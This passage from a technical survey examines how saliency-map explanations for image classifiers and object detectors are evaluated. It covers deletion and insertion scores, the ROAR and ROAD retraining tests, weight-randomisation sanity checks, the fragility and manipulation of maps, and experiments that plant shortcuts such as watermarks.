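The pointing game measures how often the brightest point of a map lies inside the box a person drew around the object. It doesn't alter the image or run the model again, so it measures plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A map whose brightest point is on the road would count as a miss, even though the classifier does use the road.

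A map can also outscore others without using any information about the model. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested whether maps for a classifier that detects AI-generated photographs pointed to the region that an editing tool had been asked to change. An edge filter, which marks outlines in the photograph and ignores the classifier, succeeded on 65% of 200 edited photographs, and a blob in the centre of the image succeeded on 56%. Occlusion, the best saliency method that they could score on every photograph, succeeded on 60.5%.

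For object detectors, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *ODExAI*, compared three methods on two detectors and two datasets. D-CLOSE is a relative of D-RISE whose random masks follow the segments of an image at several scales. G-CAME multiplies a gradient-based map by a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped window that suppresses the background. The results for Faster R-CNN on COCO were:

| Method | Brightest point in the box | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds |
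|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-CLOSE | 88.49% | 0.912 | 0.049 | 0.863 | 71.4 |
| D-RISE | 84.12% | 0.867 | 0.152 | 0.715 | 99.1 |
| G-CAME | 96.13% | 0.718 | 0.169 | 0.549 | 0.5 |

G-CAME was best at pointing and worst on insertion minus deletion in all four combinations of detector and dataset. Its window may explain both results, because it draws the brightest point towards the object whatever the detector relies on, and would dim evidence outside the box, such as the ski poles that D-RISE found. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this by removing the window, and they describe the comparison as a toy experiment. Another difference is that D-CLOSE and D-RISE build their maps by hiding parts of the image, which resembles the faithfulness test more closely than computing a gradient does.

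### Adjusting the scores for detectors

Petsiuk and colleagues used D-RISE's similarity measure to follow a detection as pixels disappear, while Jiang and colleagues kept the box fixed. Jiang and colleagues also noticed that removing even a tiny part of the image can erase a small object, so almost any reasonable map gets an excellent deletion score.

Their solution is to stop after removing or inserting three times as many pixels as the object contains, which leaves room for background that the detector may use. Suppose an object covers 1% of an image and its score falls steadily from 0.9 to 0 as pixels are removed. With a good map, the score reaches 0 after 1% of the image's pixels are removed, and with a poor one, after 3%. Deleting the whole image gives deletion scores of 0.0045 and 0.0135, which both look nearly perfect. Stopping at 3% gives 0.15 and 0.45.

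Scores with and without the cap are not comparable. D-RISE's deletion score on YOLOv3 was about 11 times as high in the tests by Jiang and colleagues as in its original paper, and the cap, the different baseline and the fixed box probably help explain the difference.

Several objects of the same class cause another problem. If a program follows the highest score for "dog" anywhere in the image, erasing the dog on the left changes nothing while the dog on the right is still visible. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, therefore proposed D-Deletion, which is the area under the curve of

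$$\max_j\; O_j\cdot\mathbf{1}[C_j = C_t]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{IoU}(b_t, b_j) > \gamma]$$

Here $O_j$ is the confidence of box $b_j$, $C_j$ is its class, and $b_t$ and $C_t$ are the target's box and class. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a box counts only if it has the target's class and overlaps the target by more than the threshold $\gamma$.

They tried it on photographs of a robot assembling a battery kit, where several identical batteries lie side by side. For single batteries, D-RISE had an ordinary deletion score of 0.621, which suggests a poor map, but a D-Deletion score of 0.031. RISE, which makes one map for the whole class, improved only from 0.766 to 0.436. With just seven photographs, these figures are more useful for illustrating the problem than for ranking the methods. The score can also change abruptly at the threshold, where a box that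 shrinks slightly can go from counting fully to not counting at all.

Each photograph in a second set contained at most one robot gripper, so the two scores should have been similar. But for D-RISE's maps of the gripper, they were 0.278 and 0.006, probably because the detector reported grippers elsewhere in the image once pixels were missing.

### Retraining on the altered images

Deleting pixels may lower the target score even if they contained no evidence, because a half-erased photograph is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most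 of the drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than from lost information.

Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), builds on this result. For each method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trained five new networks from scratch at each level. A method does well if the new networks lose a lot of accuracy, because this means the pixels it ranked highest contained information that was missing from the rest of the image.

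Across three datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking, and often worse. SmoothGrad did not help, but two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were still very likely informative to the original model. When accuracy does not fall, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a network recognises dogs by a watermark, and a faithful map marks the watermark. Once the watermark is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the dogs themselves, so accuracy barely changes and the map scores badly. ROAR is therefore closer to measuring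 which pixels are informative in the dataset than which pixels a particular network uses.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further flaw. Grey pixels form a visible shape, and a new network can learn to identify the class from that shape. When they trained a network on only the shapes for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

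They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term offsets the second, but it is 0 if the mask is plainly visible in the filled image, as it is when the removed pixels are filled with a constant grey.

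Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the shape by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adding a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. To test ROAD, they ranked eight methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when missing pixels were filled with a constant value and 0.61 when they were filled using ROAD.

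Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. Skipping it cut the time to score one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one with SmoothGrad ranked first in both orders, and those with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad ranked last. The leak may therefore partly explain ROAR's results for these methods, although the two studies used different images.

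Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the model or the data, and this often improved the maps' ROAR scores. Such processing cannot add information about the model, so a better score does not prove that a map contains more such information. They trace the improvement to a bias towards blurry maps, which also appears with ROAD. A blurred map may still rank pixels better, since neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

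### How the filling affects the result

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. For the five methods that explain a particular class, they computed deletion scores with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced it with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the image unchanged but stopped the transformer from using the patch in its calculations. These are the deletion scores for four of the methods and for a random map:

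| Map | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored close to the random map. The fifth method, GMAR, scored 0.355 in both versions, the same as the random map. The black was far darker than anything in the test scans, so a black patch probably disrupted the classifier wherever it was placed. Attention masking avoids this problem, and it clearly separated all four methods in the table from the random map.

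Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places with every filling, swapping places by margins well within the uncertainty, and HiResCAM was always last. These results support a weaker conclusion than that of Poolpol and colleagues, who say the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filling. The gap between the methods and the random map changed most. Someone who used only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps was useful.

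The results come from one classifier with an accuracy of 57%. They also depend on whether a map is made for a single class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the random map's 0.512. Comparing a single-class map with an attention map that isn't specific to any class therefore favours the single-class map.

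### Methods that optimise the scores

iGOS++, the greedy searches and Visual Precision Search optimise nearly the same quantities that later rank them, so their high scores are weak evidence that they are more faithful than other methods.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this direction with AHA, a method that trains a second network to draw maps with the best possible deletion and insertion scores. Ordinary sorting gives no useful gradient, because a small change in a pixel's value in the map either leaves the order unchanged or abruptly swaps two pixels. AHA uses a soft version of sorting in which each region can partly occupy several ranks, so the scores change smoothly as the map does.

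Schinagl and colleagues recognise that the second network could exploit weaknesses of the classifier. AHA therefore ranks grid squares instead of single pixels, changes the grid's size and position during training, and penalises isolated bright spots.

They also report measures that AHA was not trained on. One is the average drop in the target score when the image is multiplied by the map, which depends on the map's values and not just their order. On the transformer ViT-B/16, with three extra optimisation steps for each image, AHA had the best deletion score, 0.122, and the best insertion score, 0.649. The next best on both was TIS, a method that removes sets of patches from the transformer's input, with 0.142 and 0.638. TIS did better on the multiplication test, with an average drop of 11.2% against 12.5% for AHA, though AHA remained among the best.

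If a small region alone restores high confidence, that region is still sufficient for that image and baseline, however the method found it. But the circularity weakens comparisons between methods, and the result might not hold with a different filling. Tests that use a filling the search never used are more convincing. In one such test, Trędowicz and colleagues filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and iGOS++ still ranked near the top.

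### Comparing with a random map

A random map is a useful control because testing it involves the same kind of strange images and the same filling as testing the real map. If both maps lower the target score equally, the fall is not evidence that the real map is faithful. Kuturin and colleagues made this comparison central to their study of AI-generated photographs in online marketplace reviews. They blurred regions in the order given by each map, averaged the fall in the classifier's score, and subtracted the fall for a random map of the same image. A map passed if the 95% interval for this difference was entirely above zero.

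They tested 17 maps on 60 fully generated photographs and 200 photographs with local edits. Of the 15 maps from genuine methods, eight beat the random map on the generated photographs and 12 did on the edited ones. The other two maps, the edge filter and the central blob, ignore the classifier and, as expected, did not beat the random map on either set. RISE and occlusion had the largest advantages on both sets, while none of the three relatives of Grad-CAM beat the random map on either.

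A map can fail this test without being wrong. With 60 photographs, a small advantage could go unnoticed. The evidence that a photograph is generated can also be spread over the whole frame, so that no region matters much more than another. An accurate map would then be nearly uniform, and its ranking would be little better than chance.

The results also depended on the classifier. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of its saliency maps scored better than the random map on those photographs. Its score for "generated" was already so low that removing evidence could hardly lower it. For this version, filling the removed regions with the average colour instead of blurring them reversed the result for a whole family of methods based on superpixels. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat the average-colour test on the newer classifier, so the counts of eight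 and 12 apply only to removal by blurring.

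## Whether the map changes when the model changes

Researchers can test a saliency map by altering the model and keeping the image fixed, the reverse of deletion and insertion tests. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the map unchanged, the map cannot explain what the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues based two tests on this principle. They had noticed that some saliency maps looked very similar to the output of an edge filter, which uses no model.

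### Random weights and random labels

For the first test, they took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the output layer back towards the image. After each stage they made a new map and compared it with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and got similar results. They repeated the test on small networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

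The second test used a small network trained on images with shuffled labels until it predicted more than 95% of those labels correctly. Such a network has to memorise the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the method reveals nothing about how images and labels are related.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
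|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map breaks into separate patches |
| Integrated gradients | Outline stays visible, signs change | Outline stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The guided backpropagation map was nearly the same whether the network was trained or completely random, so a doctor could not have learned from it how the network estimated age.

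The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the sign of each value. Suppose an image has four pixels, two black (0) and two white (1), and the score is a weighted sum of them. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel by its weight. If the trained weights are 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the map is [0, 0, 0.5, 0.4]. With random weights of −0.6, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7, it is [0, 0, −0.3, 0.7]. Both maps are blank where the image is black, so they look alike if the colours show only the size of each value. The rank correlation between them is 0.78 without the signs and −0.33 with them. On Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible through many more stages.

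The edges have a similar explanation. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 pixel convolutional filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active ReLUs changes, and the map shows a line. This happens with any filter, including a random one.

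A method can pass the test even if its map still shows edges. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the SmoothGrad map of the bird turned into a noisy edge picture instead of pure noise. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did.

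### How the task affects the result

A photograph of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to it, and a random one may well too, because its layers still react to strokes and not to empty background. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that similar maps from the two networks on such an image do not show that the method ignores the model. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem because they show one centred object.

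They designed tasks in which a trained network has to use a part of the image that a random network would not favor. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's. In another task, each image combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After training, the map covered only the relevant photograph, while a random network's map covered both.

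Guided backpropagation therefore responds to the weights in some settings, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer the plain gradient. However, they judged the maps by eye from a few examples. Their result also does not make the method more useful on the ordinary photographs where it failed. If the trained and random networks produce the same map of a centred bird, that map cannot help a developer find out what the trained network learned about birds, whatever the reason for the similarity.

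### Why a faithful map may change only a little

Using the randomisation test to rank methods is harder to justify. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, which replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions one by one with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient and integrated gradients on the deletion test, but worse on the randomisation test.

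Part of the explanation is that noisy maps get better scores with SSIM. Its formula contains the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero if the values in each are random and independent, so a method that returned new random noise every time would score almost perfectly. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the model's weights.

Randomising from the top down also leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use the lake's surface, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake blank for both the trained and the randomised model, which makes their maps more similar.

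Strong activations also tend to persist. Suppose the next layer uses random weights to combine two groups of channels of equal size, one with activations ten times as large as the other's. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. The areas that activated the lower layers most are therefore likely to dominate both maps.

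In some networks, randomising a layer barely changes the output. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34, the class scores remained correlated with the original scores, and the LRP maps hardly changed. A completely different map would have been misleading, because the scores had not changed completely.

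Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right for partly randomised networks. But their arguments about the lower layers do not explain why guided backpropagation failed in the original experiments, because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation may also have done well in their deletion test because the sharpest edges in many photographs belong to the main object, so a picture of the edges could rank useful pixels highly without any information about the network. Including an edge filter in the comparison would have tested this.

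### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept the principle behind the test and most of the criticism of its design, and propose two replacements.

Smooth MPRT (short for "model parameter randomisation test") reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It randomises the network from the bottom layer upwards and compares maps averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image. As expected, gradient maps from before and after randomisation were more similar than in the original test, while guided backpropagation and LRP scored about the same. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the classifier VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. About nine tenths of the gap remained, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of it.

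Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many levels. A positive result means the entropy increased, as it should if the original map reflected something the network had learned. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on two ImageNet networks and two small ones. No method was consistently best, and no map reached the theoretical entropy limit for a random map.

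A histogram records how often each value occurs but not where. If a bright patch moved from a bird's head to its tail without changing in size or brightness, Efficient MPRT would give a result of 0, the same as for an unchanged map. Efficient MPRT fixes the bias towards noise, but it can therefore miss a change that any viewer would notice.

### What a pass and a failure prove

If a map fails this test, it does not distinguish the trained network from a random one for the images and comparison used, so it cannot be used to debug the network on such images. The failure does not prove that the method ignores the weights in general, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also points out, because the network's structure alone may be enough to produce a convincing map for that task.

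Passing the randomisation test proves less than failing it, because a pass shows only that the weights affect the map somehow. A method that used the weights only to generate random dots would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a vision transformer, and finds low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result does rule out maps that only trace the image's edges, but the maps could depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. The same caution applies to *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), where the maps of a trained masking network passed. Testing whether a map would reveal something the network relies on, such as a watermark, requires a network known to rely on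 it.

Randomising only the final layers of a classifier can test whether a map explains a particular class. These layers turn the network's features into class scores, so a map that explains one class should change when they are random. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that maps made by decomposing the activations of a layer barely changed in this test. Such maps show what activates the network but cannot explain why it chose one class over another. Some attention maps have the same limitation. Poolpol and colleagues note that last-layer attention and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, are not tied to any output class. Randomising only the classification layer that follows the attention layers would leave both maps unchanged.

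### Randomising a detector

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated both tests on detectors. They randomised the weights of three detectors trained on COCO, starting from the last layers, and made maps for the class and for the edges of the box. They made the maps with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad.

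They judged the maps of 15 detections by eye, using six criteria. After randomisation, a map should no longer look like an edge picture or highlight only the target object. It should spread over more than one object, differ in texture and in its range of values from the original, and contain no artefacts such as a checkerboard pattern. Each criterion added or subtracted a point, and one more point was available for meeting any of them, so the best possible score was 7:

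| Method, with or without SmoothGrad | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. The results for EfficientDet and SSD fit this, because each detector's score is the same for every method. On Faster R-CNN, however, the scores differed by 4 points between methods, twice the difference between EfficientDet and SSD.

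The architecture also changes what a method does. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet has none, so the two are practically the same there. Guided backpropagation's score of 7 on this detector is therefore practically a score for the gradient, which had already passed on classifiers. On Faster R-CNN, the low score comes partly from a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were random. The pattern also kept SSIM high even though its centre moved across the image.

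The scoring is lenient about maps that look like edge pictures, the problem that motivated the original tests. The SSD maps lost points for this but still scored 5 out of 7. The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as a pass. It reports in its discussion of the results that all the methods pass the weight test, but in its conclusion it describes the SSD maps as insensitive to the weights.

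For the label test, the researchers trained SSD on sonar images of marine debris, once with the true labels and once with random classes and shifted boxes. None of the four methods failed, although for some classes the two models' maps differed only in texture and intensity. Because the label test used only SSD, its results are not enough to support the conclusion that only EfficientDet passes both tests.

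### Maps that change when the prediction does not

A map can also fail in the opposite way, by changing a lot even though the network gives nearly the same answer. The gradient map of the head-and-tail model does this when the tail's evidence rises just above the head's.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) found that trained networks behave similarly. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier SqueezeNet had labelled correctly and raised or lowered every pixel at random by 8 brightness levels, a change that is hard to see. For the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP), fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The overall shape of the maps did not change much under random noise, so a reader who looks at regions would be misled less than one who looks at single pixels.

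Changes chosen to disrupt the map altered it more. For one photograph of a trailer truck, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the map's bright area to a cloud above the truck, and the classifier still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that such changes can produce almost any map. They altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that it looked the same, but its map now resembled the map of a cat. In another example, the map spelled out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. This worked for six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The predicted class never changed, and the class scores typically moved by about 0.001.

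Their explanation is geometric. All the images that get the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. In the head-and-tail model, the "surface" for a score of 0.9 is a line with a right-angled corner where head and tail are both 0.9. On one side of the corner the gradient points entirely towards the head, and on the other entirely towards the tail. ReLU networks have a great many such corners. If a smooth function replaces the ReLUs, the change in the direction $h$ of the gradient between two images $p$ and $q$ on the surface has a limit:

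$$\lVert h(p) - h(q)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \le \beta\, C\, d(p,q)$$

where $d(p,q)$ is the shortest distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is its sharpest curvature, and $C$ depends on the weights. The constant $\beta$ belongs to the smooth function, called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

Softplus is nearly a ReLU when $\beta$ is large, and a small $\beta$ rounds off the corner. Dombrowski and colleagues propose leaving the network unchanged for predictions but using softplus with a small $\beta$ to compute the map. In the head-and-tail model with $\beta = 10$, the head gets 0.73 and the tail 0.27 when the tail's evidence is 0.8, and they get 0.48 and 0.52 when it is 0.91. SmoothGrad gives similar values, and Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are closely related for a one-layer network. Softplus needs only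 one forward and one backward pass. In their experiments, both kinds of smoothing recovered the original maps and made new manipulations much harder, though not impossible.

A drawback of smoothing is that the map then describes a smoothed version of the network. Ghorbani and colleagues also point out that a fragile map is not necessarily wrong. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that sensitivity changes abruptly between them. A user who wants to know what the network relies on in photographs of this kind will still prefer a stable map.

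### Changing the network to change the map

A developer can also alter the map by changing the network instead of the image. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes further training that makes Grad-CAM maps highlight misleading places while the network keeps its accuracy. The new maps could still be faithful, because the training might also have changed what the network relies on. The paper includes a test that removes pixels to check for such a change.

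*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why this kind of manipulation is possible. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. Training on them determines how the score changes between realistic images, but not how it changes in other directions. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every real photograph. One network computes $x_1$ and another computes $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$. Their scores match on every real photograph, but their gradients are [1, 0] and [11, −10].

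Both gradients measure sensitivity correctly, since the second network would react strongly if the two pixels differed. But the two pixels never differ in a real photograph, so the large values don't show how the network handles real photographs. There, both pixels change together, and the two scores change at the same rate. An auditor checking a network that someone else trained should therefore edit the image in realistic ways and observe the output, as well as looking at the gradient map.

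## Whether the map finds a shortcut that is known to be there

Randomising the weights tests whether a map depends on the network at all. To test whether a map reveals a particular shortcut, researchers usually plant one by adding a marker to the training images of one class.

Researchers then have to confirm that the network relies on the marker, because it may have learned to recognise the objects instead. If it does rely on the marker, its accuracy should be high when the marker appears with its class and fall when it doesn't. Next, they check whether the maps are bright at the marker. They should also check that maps for a network that does not rely on the marker are dim in the same place. Many demonstrations leave out this last check. Without it, a method that highlights every sharp-edged mark in every image, such as an edge filter, would get a perfect result.

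### Markers that the maps found

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook largely written by an AI model, includes a small experiment with this control. One network learned to tell cats from cars on 300 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. A second trained on the same photographs, but with a 5×5-pixel white square in the top-left corner of every car picture.

| | Ordinary network | Network trained with the square |
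|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 86.5% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy on marked images | 83.5% | 98.0% |
| Gradient map peaks in the corner, marked images | 0% | 96% |
| Grad-CAM peaks in the corner, marked images | 0% | 100% |
| Gradient map peaks in the corner, clean images | – | 56% |
| Grad-CAM peaks in the corner, clean images | – | 92% |

The second network's accuracies show that it relied on the square, and both kinds of map highlighted it. Neither map of the ordinary network peaked there. Maps of clean images that highlight the empty corner can also be correct, because the square's absence is evidence for "cat" in this network. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy of the two methods for detecting the shortcut, but the experiment tested only one pair of networks and one marker. The ordinary network was also never trained on images with the square, so a network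 trained with it equally often on cats and cars would be a harder control.

Petsiuk and colleagues put a dot on a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the COCO training images, then trained the object detector YOLOv3 on them. On unmodified test images, average precision fell by 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, but did not fall for the other classes. The detector had therefore learned to rely partly on the dots.

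When the researchers moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector reported a second hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map of this false alarm highlighted the dot. Moving the dot inside the box made the predicted box narrower. The average map for all hydrants had a bright spot at the top-left corner, which could have alerted a developer who didn't know about the dots. The detector also labelled a hydrant as a bottle. In a caption, the paper attributes this error to the dot, but in the main text it attributes the error to the resemblance between the tops of hydrants and bottles.

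Petsiuk and colleagues did not report maps for a detector trained without dots. This omission matters less for D-RISE than for gradient methods, because D-RISE highlights the dot only if detections match the target better when the dot is visible.

### Forcing the network to rely on the marker

A network trained on pictures with a planted marker may also use other features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier test in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. The test counted a map as correct only if it highlighted the background. But a network trained on these pictures was accurate when shown either the backgrounds alone or the animals alone, so a map that highlighted the animal could have been correct.

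To make the original content useless for predicting the label, they took photographs of two easily confused bird species and replaced the labels with random ones. They then altered every picture that had been given one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or dimming the centre. A network can then do better than chance only by using the alteration.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured the share of a map's total importance that fell in the altered region $F$:

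$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. The region covers every place where the alteration could appear, because a network can also use its absence. The share should be close to 100%. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. A uniform map would score 40%.

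This measure is strict, because the share can be low even when the shortcut is easy to see on the map. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of an image and its pixels are ten times as bright on the map as the rest. Its share of the map's total brightness is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, although anyone looking at the map would notice the watermark.

Other results are harder to explain away. The networks must have relied more on the alteration as training continued and accuracy rose, but the share rose clearly and consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. The maps also often marked a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction. Zhou and colleagues point out that methods such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but cannot easily add one. iGOS++ should have the same limit, since replacing pixels with a blurred copy never adds a watermark.

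They recommend that, before analysing a real model, researchers train a network that has to use a known feature and check whether the planned method highlights it.

### The watermark study

Clark and colleagues included the harder control in their study of cats and dogs. They used 4,800 photographs of each animal and a translucent watermark, a light logo with text in the upper part of the picture. Besides the networks described earlier, which trained with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, they trained others with it on half of each animal or on none. There were 25 networks of each kind, from five random divisions of the photographs and five random starts. The average AUROC scores were:

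| Watermark in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned the shortcut. Those in the second were trained on just as many watermarks but performed equally well no matter how the watermarks were distributed.

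The researchers then made maps of the same test images with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based version of SHAP) and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. For comparison, they applied an edge filter that ignores the network. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image, so 1 means that the watermark gets no special emphasis. The results for cats with a watermark were:

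| Method | Trained with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Trained with half of each | Trained with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between about 1.0 and 1.2 for every method, so the watermark was bright whether or not the network had learned it as a shortcut. A score of 1.89 on an integrated gradients map would be weak evidence that the network relied on the watermark, because a network that had not learned the shortcut scored 1.72.

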